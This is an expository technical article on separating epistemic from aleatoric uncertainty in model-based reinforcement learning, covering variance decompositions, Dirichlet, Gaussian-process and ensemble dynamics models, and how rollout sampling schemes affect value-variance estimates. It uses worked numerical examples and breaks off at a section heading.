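# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about returns in model-based reinforcement learning, and how to estimate the variance of values

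## Returns, values and the two kinds of uncertainty about them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to act by trial and error. The agent, such as a game-playing program or the controller of a wind turbine, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its task is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also fits a model of the environment to the data it has gathered and uses the model to predict how much reward a given way of acting would earn.

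A predicted return can be wrong for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which can make the same behaviour earn a high return once and nothing the next time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know how likely each outcome is. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so an agent has to measure them separately to explore well or to avoid trusting its model too much.

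### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

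An agent that starts in some state and follows a policy produces one sequence of states, actions and rewards, which is an episode. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards in that episode:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, which is safe only if episodes end.

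The return $G$ is random and usually differs from one run of the policy $\pi$ to the next. The *value* of the policy from a state is the expected return in one fixed environment, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s]$, which is a single number. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) uses the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

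Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. If there are finitely many states, this gives one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve the equations exactly. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, solve them without simulation, using one matrix inversion, $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \mathbf{T})^{-1}\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{T}$ holds the state-to-state probabilities under the policy and $\mathbf{r}$ the reward in each state. The transition function, rewards and policy determine the value exactly, so for a fixed policy, any uncertainty about the value must come from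 uncertainty about the model.

### Learning a model and doubting it

In practice, the agent does not know $p$. Model-free methods estimate values directly from experienced rewards. Model-based methods estimate the transition function (and often the rewards) and compute values from the estimate. The common argument for model-based methods is that the agent needs fewer steps in the real environment because it can practice in its model.

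Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper they first presented in 1999, complained that virtually all model-based methods of the time kept a point estimate, one best guess at the dynamics, and then acted as if it were correct. They proposed to keep a probability for every possible MDP and to update those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(M \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid M)\, P(M)$$

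This is the *posterior over models*. It raises the probability of the MDPs that make the observed transitions likely and lowers the rest.

Suppose the agent treats each state-action pair separately and starts from a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. The posterior is then also a Dirichlet distribution, and the agent needs only to count how often each action in each state led to each next state. According to Dearden and colleagues, this takes essentially the same work as keeping a point estimate. A generic prior can still cause problems when there are many states and few data, because it spreads probability over next states that nobody has observed. Valdettaro and Faisal modelled intensive-care records as an MDP with 752 patient states, and under a symmetric Dirichlet prior the posterior stayed so spread out that transitions looked essentially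 random.

Averaging the transition probabilities over the posterior gives the *mean model*. This model is convenient, but Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* that it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a button either always opens a door or never does, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Both candidate models are deterministic, but in the mean model the button opens the door half the time.

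### Aleatoric and epistemic

The terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" come from engineers who assess risk. "Aleatory" derives from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) credits the distinction between randomness and lack of knowledge to a 1990 paper by Apostolakis. Seismologists also used the distinction heavily. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a method for estimating earthquake hazard in which much, if not most, of the effort would go into handling the two kinds of uncertainty.

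Machine-learning papers tend to cite *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) for the definitions. It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. This test is pragmatic, and its result depends on who is modeling and with what data and models. Structural engineers still use the distinction. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito et al., 2026) starts from the observation that both kinds often occur and interact in the same problem.

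Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a good pair of examples. Will a flipped coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both questions, but a dictionary settles only the one about the word. (They also concede that "reducible" gets blurry once a learner may add new kinds of measurement.)

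*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty with two experiments. The first runs a fixed policy many times in one MDP, and the spread of the returns is aleatoric. The second draws many MDPs from the posterior and runs the same policy many times in each, and the spread of the average returns across MDPs is epistemic. The aleatoric part includes any randomness in the policy, since a stochastic policy can produce variable returns even in a deterministic environment.

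### Splitting the variance of the return

The two experiments correspond to the two terms in the law of total variance. Let $M$ be a model drawn from the posterior and held fixed for a whole episode, and let $G$ be the policy's return in $M$. Let $V_M$ be the policy's value in $M$ and $\sigma^2_M$ the variance of its return there.

A variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, so within model $M$ the mean square of the return is $\sigma^2_M + V_M^2$. Averaging over the posterior gives $\mathbb{E}[G^2] = \mathbb{E}_M[\sigma^2_M] + \mathbb{E}_M[V_M^2]$. The overall mean of the return is $\mathbb{E}_M[V_M]$. Subtract its square from both sides, and what remains is

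$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(G)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[\sigma^2_M]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M(V_M)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the *return variance*, averaged over models, and the epistemic term is the *value variance*, the spread of the value across models. Return variance measures how much the return varies by chance, and it can be positive even in a perfectly known environment. Value variance is zero in a known environment, however random, because the value there is a single number.

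Papers do not always distinguish returns from values. *Value Flows* (2025) uses "return" in the standard sense. Its method estimates the variance of the return for each state and action, treats it as environmental noise, and gives extra training weight to transitions where it is high. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) instead treat the transition probabilities as the random variables and apply a risk measure to a policy's "random return", which is a value by the definitions above. A reader who assumes that "variance of the return" means the same thing in both papers can end up with the wrong term of the identity.

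Valdettaro and Faisal computed both terms for a small grid world in which a random push sometimes moves the agent downward. The epistemic part fell as the dataset grew, and the aleatoric part rose with the probability of a push, as expected. They also tried an earlier approach that trains an ensemble of networks to predict return distributions without explicitly modelling uncertainty about the transitions. The ensemble finished training with low epistemic uncertainty on every dataset, including uninformative ones, which shows that a method's "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates may not measure those uncertainties.

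### A two-step example

Luis and colleagues illustrate their theory with a task small enough to work out by hand, in which the agent makes no decisions. From the start, it moves to a halfway state with probability $\delta$; otherwise the episode ends with no reward. From the halfway state, it receives a reward of 100 with probability $\beta$ and nothing otherwise. There is no discounting. The agent does not know the two probabilities exactly. Its posterior over models gives equal probability to the four combinations of $\delta = 0.7$ or $0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$ or $0.4$.

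In each model the chance of winning is $\delta\beta$, so the value from the start is $100\,\delta\beta$. A prize of 100 with win probability $q$ has variance $100^2 \times q(1-q)$.

| δ | β | Value | Return variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 35 | 2,275 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 28 | 2,016 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 | 1,824 |
| Average | | 29.25 | 2,053.75 |

The four values differ from their mean by 5.75, −1.25, 0.75 and −5.25. The average of the squared differences is the value variance, 15.69, which Luis and colleagues round to 15.7. Adding the aleatoric variance of 2,053.75 gives a total return variance of about 2,069, of which 0.76% is epistemic. In the same units as the prize, the standard deviation of the return due to chance is about 45, and that of the value due to uncertainty about the model is about 4.

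The value from the halfway state is either 50 or 40, so its variance is 25, in addition to an average return variance of 2,450.

The mean model has $\delta = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.45$. Its value is 29.25, which equals the average of the four values because the two unknowns are independent. Its return variance is $100^2 \times 0.2925 \times 0.7075$, again about 2,069. A learner that kept only the mean model would therefore get the total variance exactly right but attribute all of it to chance.

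### Why a learner needs the small part

Someone who must play this task once can ignore the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because the probability of winning the prize is 0.2925 whatever the source of the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as a familiar Bayesian argument and reply that the distinction matters when the decision-maker can refuse, wait, or act to learn more.

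The distinction also matters when there is more than one episode, because averaging over episodes reduces the variance due to chance but not the variance due to uncertainty about the model. Over $n$ episodes in the same unknown environment, the variance of the average return is $15.69 + 2{,}053.75/n$. The epistemic term, 15.69, equals the aleatoric term at about 131 episodes and makes up 88% of the total at 1,000. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned engineers about the underlying mechanism, in which shared ignorance makes separate random events dependent. One win in the two-step task raises the predicted chance of winning the next episode from 29.25% to 29.79%, though the episodes are independent under each of the four models.

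With more data, the value variance shrinks towards zero, but the return variance does not. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and the agent plays 100 episodes that match those odds exactly: 70 reach the halfway state and 35 win. The value variance drops from 15.7 to 9.6, and after 1,000 such episodes it is practically zero. The return variance settles at 2,275, which is higher than the average return variance the agent started with. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) builds an exploration bonus from the variance of the model's parameters, which tends to zero with experience "regardless of how stochastic the world is". A lemma in *EUBRL* (2025) shows that, for Dirichlet posteriors, the variance of the transition estimates shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of observations, up to a constant.

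At the other extreme, with no data, the uncertainty need not be purely epistemic. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) uses the sanity check that all uncertainty should be epistemic when there is no data, and its estimator passes. But an agent that began the two-step task with every $\delta$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely would face a total variance of 1,875, of which only 486 is epistemic, because the agent already knows that the task involves chance.

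Suppose the agent can choose between the two-step task and a lottery that pays 100 with a known probability of 0.2925. The return has the same mean and total variance for both, so an agent that compares only these has no reason to prefer either. But the task may turn out to be worth 30 or 35, while the lottery is known to be worth 29.25. Dearden and colleagues measure how much such uncertainty matters by the agent's expected gain from learning an option's true value before choosing. The gain is 1.6 per episode for the task (the average of 5.75, 0.75 and two zeros) and zero for the lottery.

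Total variance can also be a misleading guide to exploration. A known lottery that pays 200 with half that probability has the same mean and a variance of nearly 5,000. An agent that sought out high total variance would play it forever and learn nothing, because the variance never falls. Luis and colleagues make the same objection to any estimate that combines the two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty also directly affects the choice of action. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observe that the best action in a state is the one with the highest optimal $Q$, so uncertainty about $Q$ is uncertainty about which action is best.

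Experimental support comes from a simpler setting, in which a learner picks inputs to label for a prediction task. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) compared choosing inputs by epistemic and by total uncertainty, using entropy in place of variance. After 150 rounds on a noisy simulated river, the epistemic rule reached a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for the total-uncertainty rule. On a problem whose noise level varied with the input, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92. On a third problem they were nearly equal, because epistemic and total uncertainty were high in the same places.

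The most direct way to estimate the epistemic part is to subtract an estimate of the average return variance from an estimate of the total variance, but the result is very sensitive to errors in those estimates. In the two-step example, a 1% error in the average return variance is about 20.5, which is more than the entire value variance.

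## How a learned dynamics model separates noise from missing data

Most model-based methods separate the two uncertainties within the dynamics model at each step, which avoids subtracting one large variance from another. Each setting of the model's parameters predicts a distribution over next states, and the spread of that distribution counts as noise. Limited data leave many settings plausible, and the disagreement between their predictions counts as missing knowledge.

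One-step predictions need this care because their errors carry forward. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) compares a predicted trajectory to a chain, in which one badly wrong transition can make the whole policy useless.

### Counting transitions

If the environment has few states, the Dirichlet posterior gives the split in closed form. Take an action with two possible next states. Let $m$ be the posterior mean probability of the first one, and $n$ the sum of the counts, including the "pseudo-counts" that the prior contributes. Across the posterior, the unknown probability has variance

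$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n+1}$$

If the outcome is coded as 1 when the first state follows and 0 otherwise, its total variance is $m(1-m)$, so the epistemic share is $1/(n+1)$ and the rest is noise. The epistemic share is a third under a uniform prior with no data ($n=2$) and a tenth after seven observations ($n=9$).

In the two-step example, $\delta$ has mean 0.65 and variance 0.0025. Since $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$ is 91 times 0.0025, the agent is as sure of $\delta$ as a Dirichlet learner whose counts sum to 90. For $\beta$, with mean 0.45 and the same variance, the counts would sum to 98. A learner with these counts would get the same value variance as before, 15.69, because the variance of a product of two independent quantities depends only on their means and variances. At the start state, the total one-step variance is 0.2275, of which 0.225 comes from noise and 0.0025 from uncertainty about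 $\delta$.

Counting visits fails when there are many states or the states are continuous. With counts alone, a visit to one state gives the learner no information about neighbouring states, and a robot may never be in exactly the same state twice.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it lets what the learner sees at one input inform its predictions at others. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs covary, usually more strongly the closer the inputs are. For a dynamics model, $x$ is a state and action, and the output is one coordinate of the next state, $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The predictive variance at $x$ is

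$$\underbrace{k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the training inputs and $\mathbf{k}$ those between the training inputs and $x$. The subtracted term is the part of the prior variance that the data have removed.

If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, one observation at $x$ cuts the epistemic variance to 0.2 and ten observations cut it to 0.024, while the noise variance stays at 0.25. Far from all the data, the epistemic variance goes back up to 1. This behaviour makes Gaussian processes attractive when there is very little data. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used them in PILCO (2011), which improves a policy against the whole distribution of plausible dynamics instead of one best guess. PILCO learned to swing up and balance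 a pendulum on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

Standard Gaussian process regression assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere. With constant noise, ranking inputs by total variance gives the same order as ranking them by epistemic variance, so a learner choosing where to sample doesn't need to separate epistemic from aleatoric variance. Real dynamics often violate these assumptions. Depeweg and colleagues ran a Gaussian process as a baseline in their 2018 data-collection tests, and it scored worst on all three problems. On the simulated river, its test log-likelihood was −3.22, far below that of the neural network the other learners used. Exact Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation, which grows as the cube of the number of observations.

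### Neural networks with a latent variable

The network in that comparison can represent noise of almost any shape. Its prediction is

$$y = f(x, z; W) + \epsilon$$

where $W$ are the network's weights, $\epsilon$ is a little Gaussian noise, and $z$ is a latent variable, a random input that nobody observes and that the learner draws afresh for each prediction. Because $z$ passes through the network, it can push the output towards one of two separate values, or spread it widely at some inputs and narrowly at others. The learner also keeps an approximate posterior over $W$.

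To split the uncertainty, the learner draws one set of weights, holds it fixed and draws $z$ and $\epsilon$ many times. The spread of those outputs is aleatoric. It then repeats the exercise with other weights, and the differences between the resulting distributions are epistemic. (During training each data point has its own inferred $z$, but a new point offers no evidence about its $z$, so predictions use the prior.)

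Depeweg and colleagues tested this on a function that equals $10\sin x$ half the time and $10\cos x$ the other half, with many observations at small $x$ and few at large $x$. The aleatoric estimate was lowest near $x = 0.75$, where the two curves cross and the distribution of outcomes has one peak instead of two. The epistemic estimate rose with $x$ as the data became sparser.

In the river environment, an agent that drifts past the far edge returns to the start. The model learned from 7,500 transitions of random exploration. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, next to the edge where the agent is sent back. The dynamics there are harder to learn and need more data, so epistemic uncertainty does not depend only on how few observations lie nearby.

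The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends heavily on how the posterior is approximated. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard. On the same data and with the same network, one setting of their method gave a similar split, but other settings, including ordinary variational Bayes, did not. They later used the split to define a risk criterion for control from fixed data, so that criterion also depends on the approximation.

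### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

Ensembles are a cruder and more popular solution. In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which trains five networks, each on a different random resampling of the same transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next state, and is trained to maximize the likelihood of the observed next state. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched the final performance of the model-free methods Soft Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization with 8 and 125 times fewer samples, respectively.

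Suppose the ensemble has $M$ members, and member $i$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. Treat the members as equally plausible models, so that the prediction is their equal mixture. The law of total variance, which split the variance of the return over a whole episode, applies to a single step too. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the members' means, it gives

$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{average noise variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

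Take three members that predict where a robot will be after its next step:

| Member | Predicted mean | Predicted noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.15 |

The average noise variance is 0.15. The members' means deviate from the overall mean of 1.3 by −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, so the average squared deviation is 0.087. The total variance is 0.237, of which 37% is epistemic. If the three members are samples from a wider posterior, dividing by two instead of three corrects for the small sample and raises the epistemic estimate to 0.13. An estimate of spread from three samples is rough with either divisor.

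The variances from noise and disagreement add up to the total variance, but the standard deviations don't add up in the same way: they are 0.39 for noise, 0.29 for disagreement and 0.49 for the total. Disagreement among an ensemble of critics is measured in the same way, but using their value estimates instead of predicted next states.

### Variance or entropy

Many papers measure uncertainty by entropy instead, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ for a discrete outcome. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits in a similar way:

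$$H(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W[H(y \mid W)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;W)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters, which is how much observing the outcome is expected to reduce the learner's entropy over the parameters. For the first step of the two-step example, the averaged prediction of 0.65 has entropy 0.6474 and the predictions under the two candidate values of $\delta$ have average entropy 0.6419, so the mutual information is 0.0055 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

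Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove that the two splits are the same identity under two ways of measuring distance. For a yes-or-no outcome with average probability $\mu$, the mutual information is roughly the variance of the predictions divided by $2\mu(1-\mu)$. The same disagreement therefore counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Two inputs, each with two equally plausible predictions, show how the ranking can flip:

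| Input | Predicted probabilities | Variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| B | 0.01 and 0.07 | 0.0009 | 0.0131 |

Input A is more uncertain when measured by variance, but input B is more uncertain when measured by mutual information, because its predicted probabilities of 1% and 7% differ by a factor of seven.

Continuous states can produce larger reversals between the rankings by mutual information and by epistemic variance. If the uncertainty about the mean and the noise are both Gaussian, with variances $v$ and $\sigma^2$, the mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$, which depends only on their ratio. An input with $v=1$ and $\sigma^2=100$ scores 0.005, while one with $v=\sigma^2=0.01$ scores 0.35, although its epistemic variance is a hundred times smaller. Ranking by mutual information selects inputs where one observation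 would proportionally reduce the uncertainty about the mean the most, while ranking by epistemic variance selects inputs where the predicted mean could be furthest off.

The choice between variance and entropy can follow from the loss a decision-maker faces. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. Under this definition, squared error leads to variance and logarithmic loss to entropy. Variance is the natural choice for estimating the variance of a value, since values are averages of rewards. Depeweg and colleagues note that entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and for continuous outcomes it can be negative (a Gaussian with variance 0.01 has an entropy of −0.88), which makes little sense as an amount of noise.

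Neither measure depends on the values of the next states. Input B might matter more if the rare outcome is a crash, and input A might not matter at all if both next states lead to the same return.

### Where the split goes wrong

All of these formulas assume that one of the candidate models is right. If none is, the model's errors end up in the noise term. For example, a drone's dynamics model that has no input for wind will treat gusts as randomness. More flight data won't change that, but a wind sensor would.

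Alamri and colleagues measured this effect in a classification task with known probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes. Logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, made predictions that stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities however much data it received. So did neural networks with one or two units per layer, even with 20,000 examples. Wider networks removed this excess uncertainty. The usual rule, that any uncertainty remaining after more data is noise, would have wrongly classified the excess as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue more generally that unaccounted bias inflates the aleatoric estimate and deflates the epistemic one.

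In Alamri and colleagues' experiments with only 200 examples, wide networks nearly memorised the data and became overconfident, and predictions were closest to the truth at an intermediate width. As the amount of data grew, a flexible network became *more* uncertain, because it had been overconfident at first.

The members of an ensemble can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a task with a hidden coin flip and two regions. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In the second region, the label matches the coin 90% of the time. A learner should therefore report 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty about a label in the second region, however many examples it has from the first. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many instances of this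 task. The members' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because each network had learned the best single answer, 50%. If the members had been sampled faithfully from the posterior, about half would have predicted 10% and half 90%.

That result concerns networks trained across many tasks to answer from whatever data they receive, and PETS does not work that way. Young's other result is closer to PETS. In a linear model with more parameters than data points, gradient descent does not change the part of the initial weights that the data leave unconstrained, so the ensemble members' disagreement away from the data is randomness left over from initialisation. Doubling the scale of the initial weights quadruples the reported epistemic variance with the same data. The experiments matched the formula to a median error of 1.9%. Young expects practical ensembles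 to fall somewhere between these two cases, which is plausible, but neither experiment used a deep dynamics model. Valdettaro and Faisal did see a failure on uninformative datasets, where an ensemble ended training with low epistemic uncertainty, and this is at least consistent with Young's results.

The noise variance is also hard to estimate when data are scarce. Suppose a learner sees five transitions from the same state and action, with true noise variance $\sigma^2$, and fits a mean and a variance by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance averages $0.8\sigma^2$, and its typical error is more than half of $\sigma^2$. That error is larger than the epistemic variance the learner wants to isolate, which is only $0.2\sigma^2$ for the mean. The problem is worse for flexible networks, which can raise the likelihood without limit by passing exactly through a lone observation and shrinking the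 variance there. Away from the data, nothing constrains the variance output. Chua and colleagues found that it could collapse towards zero or explode, so they had to bound it to the range seen in training. If uncorrected, such errors would compound over the steps of a rollout.

In practice, the two estimates may separate poorly. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many methods, including deep ensembles, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

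A correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. In the Dirichlet model, the aleatoric variance is exactly $n$ times the epistemic variance, so the two correlate perfectly across state-action pairs with equal counts, even though both are correct. A more troubling finding from the same experiments is that the noise estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did, although a sound estimate of noise has no reason to respond to unfamiliarity. The experiments mostly used image classifiers, and a dynamics model with uneven data coverage might do better or worse.

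### The dispute over the distinction

Some researchers conclude that the distinction itself is flawed. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that people use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for at least four different ideas: how uncertain a prediction is, how that uncertainty will change with more data, how accurate the prediction is, and how dispersed the data are. They stress that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, and that this estimate is sometimes very bad.

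In the two-step example, the first step has a total variance of 0.2275, of which the formula attributes 0.0025 to ignorance. If $\delta$ is really 0.7, unlimited data will reduce the total by 0.0175, to 0.21. If $\delta$ is really 0.6, the total will rise by 0.0125, to 0.24. The formula's 0.0025 is the average reduction over the two cases, and it is correct only because the posterior is correct and the data can eventually reveal $\delta$.

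Kirchhof and colleagues object that the definitions contradict each other. For the button that either always opens a door or never does, researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement between models would say it is at its maximum, because the two candidate models disagree completely. Those who measure it by how many models remain plausible would say it is close to zero, since only two are left. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven such schools of thought. They are mainly concerned with chatbots, where an ambiguous question looks like irreducible noise until the chatbot asks the user what they meant. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, by Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, would add a third category for uncertainty about the domain.

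Young objects with a proof that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is mutual information, and the standard definition, which is uncertainty that goes away with more training data. In a noiseless version of the hidden-coin task, all the uncertainty about the second region counts as epistemic under the measure, yet no amount of data from the first region reduces it. Young proposes three categories: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would reduce. In the noiseless task, a single observation from the second region removes all the uncertainty about that region.

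Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier replied to the critics in 2026 in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on a stated setup, which specifies whether the learner may collect more data, measure new features or use a richer class of models. The same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas and unstated assumptions, but the dichotomy still holds.

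This seems right as far as it goes, but accepting it means agreeing with much of what the critics said. Young anticipated this argument and argues that few people would defend the literal definition if asked, but that many systems rely on it anyway, for instance when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. Alamri and colleagues propose asking which resource would reduce an uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise notes that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already made the classification depend on the modeler in 2009. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to keep the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric".

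The law of total variance still holds, and the value variance is well defined for any posterior over models, whatever we call it. But more data may not shrink this variance, and for a reinforcement learner, whether it does depends on which data the learner can get.

Suppose the agent in the two-step example has a large log of past episodes, but the log stops at the halfway state. The agent can learn $\delta$ exactly but nothing about $\beta$. Unlimited logs of this kind reduce the value variance of 15.69 by 5.06 on average. The remaining 10.63 stays until the agent gets data from after the halfway state. An agent that can act in the environment can collect that data itself. For an offline learner, which has only the log, this uncertainty is as permanent as noise, but it doesn't average out over many episodes as noise does.

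Young shows that if a fraction $\eta$ of the observations come from the informative region, the number of observations needed grows as $1/\eta$. If one logged episode in ten thousand continues past the halfway state, the learner needs about ten thousand more episodes to see the prize draw once.

An agent that can choose its data also has to decide what it wants to learn from them. Young derives an exact expression for how much an observation reduces the uncertainty about a particular target. It is the information that the observation gives about the unknown, minus the information it would still give if the target were already known. The second term can be larger, in which case the observation increases the uncertainty about the target. In one Gaussian-process example, going from 2 to 32 observations in the familiar region raised the epistemic uncertainty about a point outside it from 0.0115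 to 0.0145 nats. An agent that explores only to learn about its dynamics model ignores the second term, so it can devote episodes to transitions that are irrelevant to the value of any policy it would use.

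## What long simulated rollouts do to the two uncertainties

In a simulated rollout, the learner picks an action, samples the next state from its dynamics model, and repeats from there. The noise is sampled independently at each step, so its effects partly cancel, whereas an error in the model can push the rollout in the same direction at every step.

Suppose a robot moves along a line with an unknown constant drift, plus independent noise with variance 0.04 at each step. The members of an ensemble disagree about the drift with variance 0.01. After one step, the predicted position has a total variance of 0.05, a fifth of which is epistemic. After 20 steps, the noise contributes $20 \times 0.04 = 0.8$. The position error caused by a wrong drift is 20 times larger than after one step, so its variance is 400 times larger, or 4.0. The epistemic share is therefore 83%. Whether a learner's variance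 estimate reflects this growth depends on how the learner samples its rollouts.

### One ensemble member per rollout, or a new one at every step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018), which introduced PETS, defines two ways to sample. TS1 picks a random ensemble member at every step, while TS∞ picks one at the start and keeps it for the whole rollout. The argument for TS∞ is that the environment's true dynamics don't change during a rollout, so a plausible guess about them shouldn't either.

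TS∞ also preserves the split between the two uncertainties, because the learner can group the rollouts by member and separate the spread within groups from the spread between them. TS1 gives every rollout a mixture of members, so the groups no longer exist and disagreement looks like extra noise. For the robot after 20 steps:

| | Variance from noise | Variance from disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
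| One member per rollout (TS∞) | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| New member at each step (TS1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| True environment | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

TS1 therefore overstates how random the environment is (1.0 against 0.8) and greatly understates how unsure the learner should be about the robot's position (1.0 against 4.8).

In the two-step example, TS∞ recovers the values of the four models and therefore the value variance of 15.69. TS1 behaves like the mean model, so it gets the total variance right but can't divide it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Grouping the rollouts by the member that predicted the first step recovers only 5.06, the part due to $\delta$.

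Chua and colleagues compared both schemes with cruder ones, including a single rollout of mean predictions. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scheme. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks and single deterministic networks. More advanced ways of propagating uncertainty seemed to bring only minor improvements. But PETS ranks action sequences by their average reward over 20 rollouts and never uses the spread, so the experiment provides little evidence about which scheme to use for estimating value variance. Twenty rollouts would also be far too few for that. With four rollouts per model in the two-step example, chance alone would add over 500 to the variance of the models' average returns.

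### Moment matching

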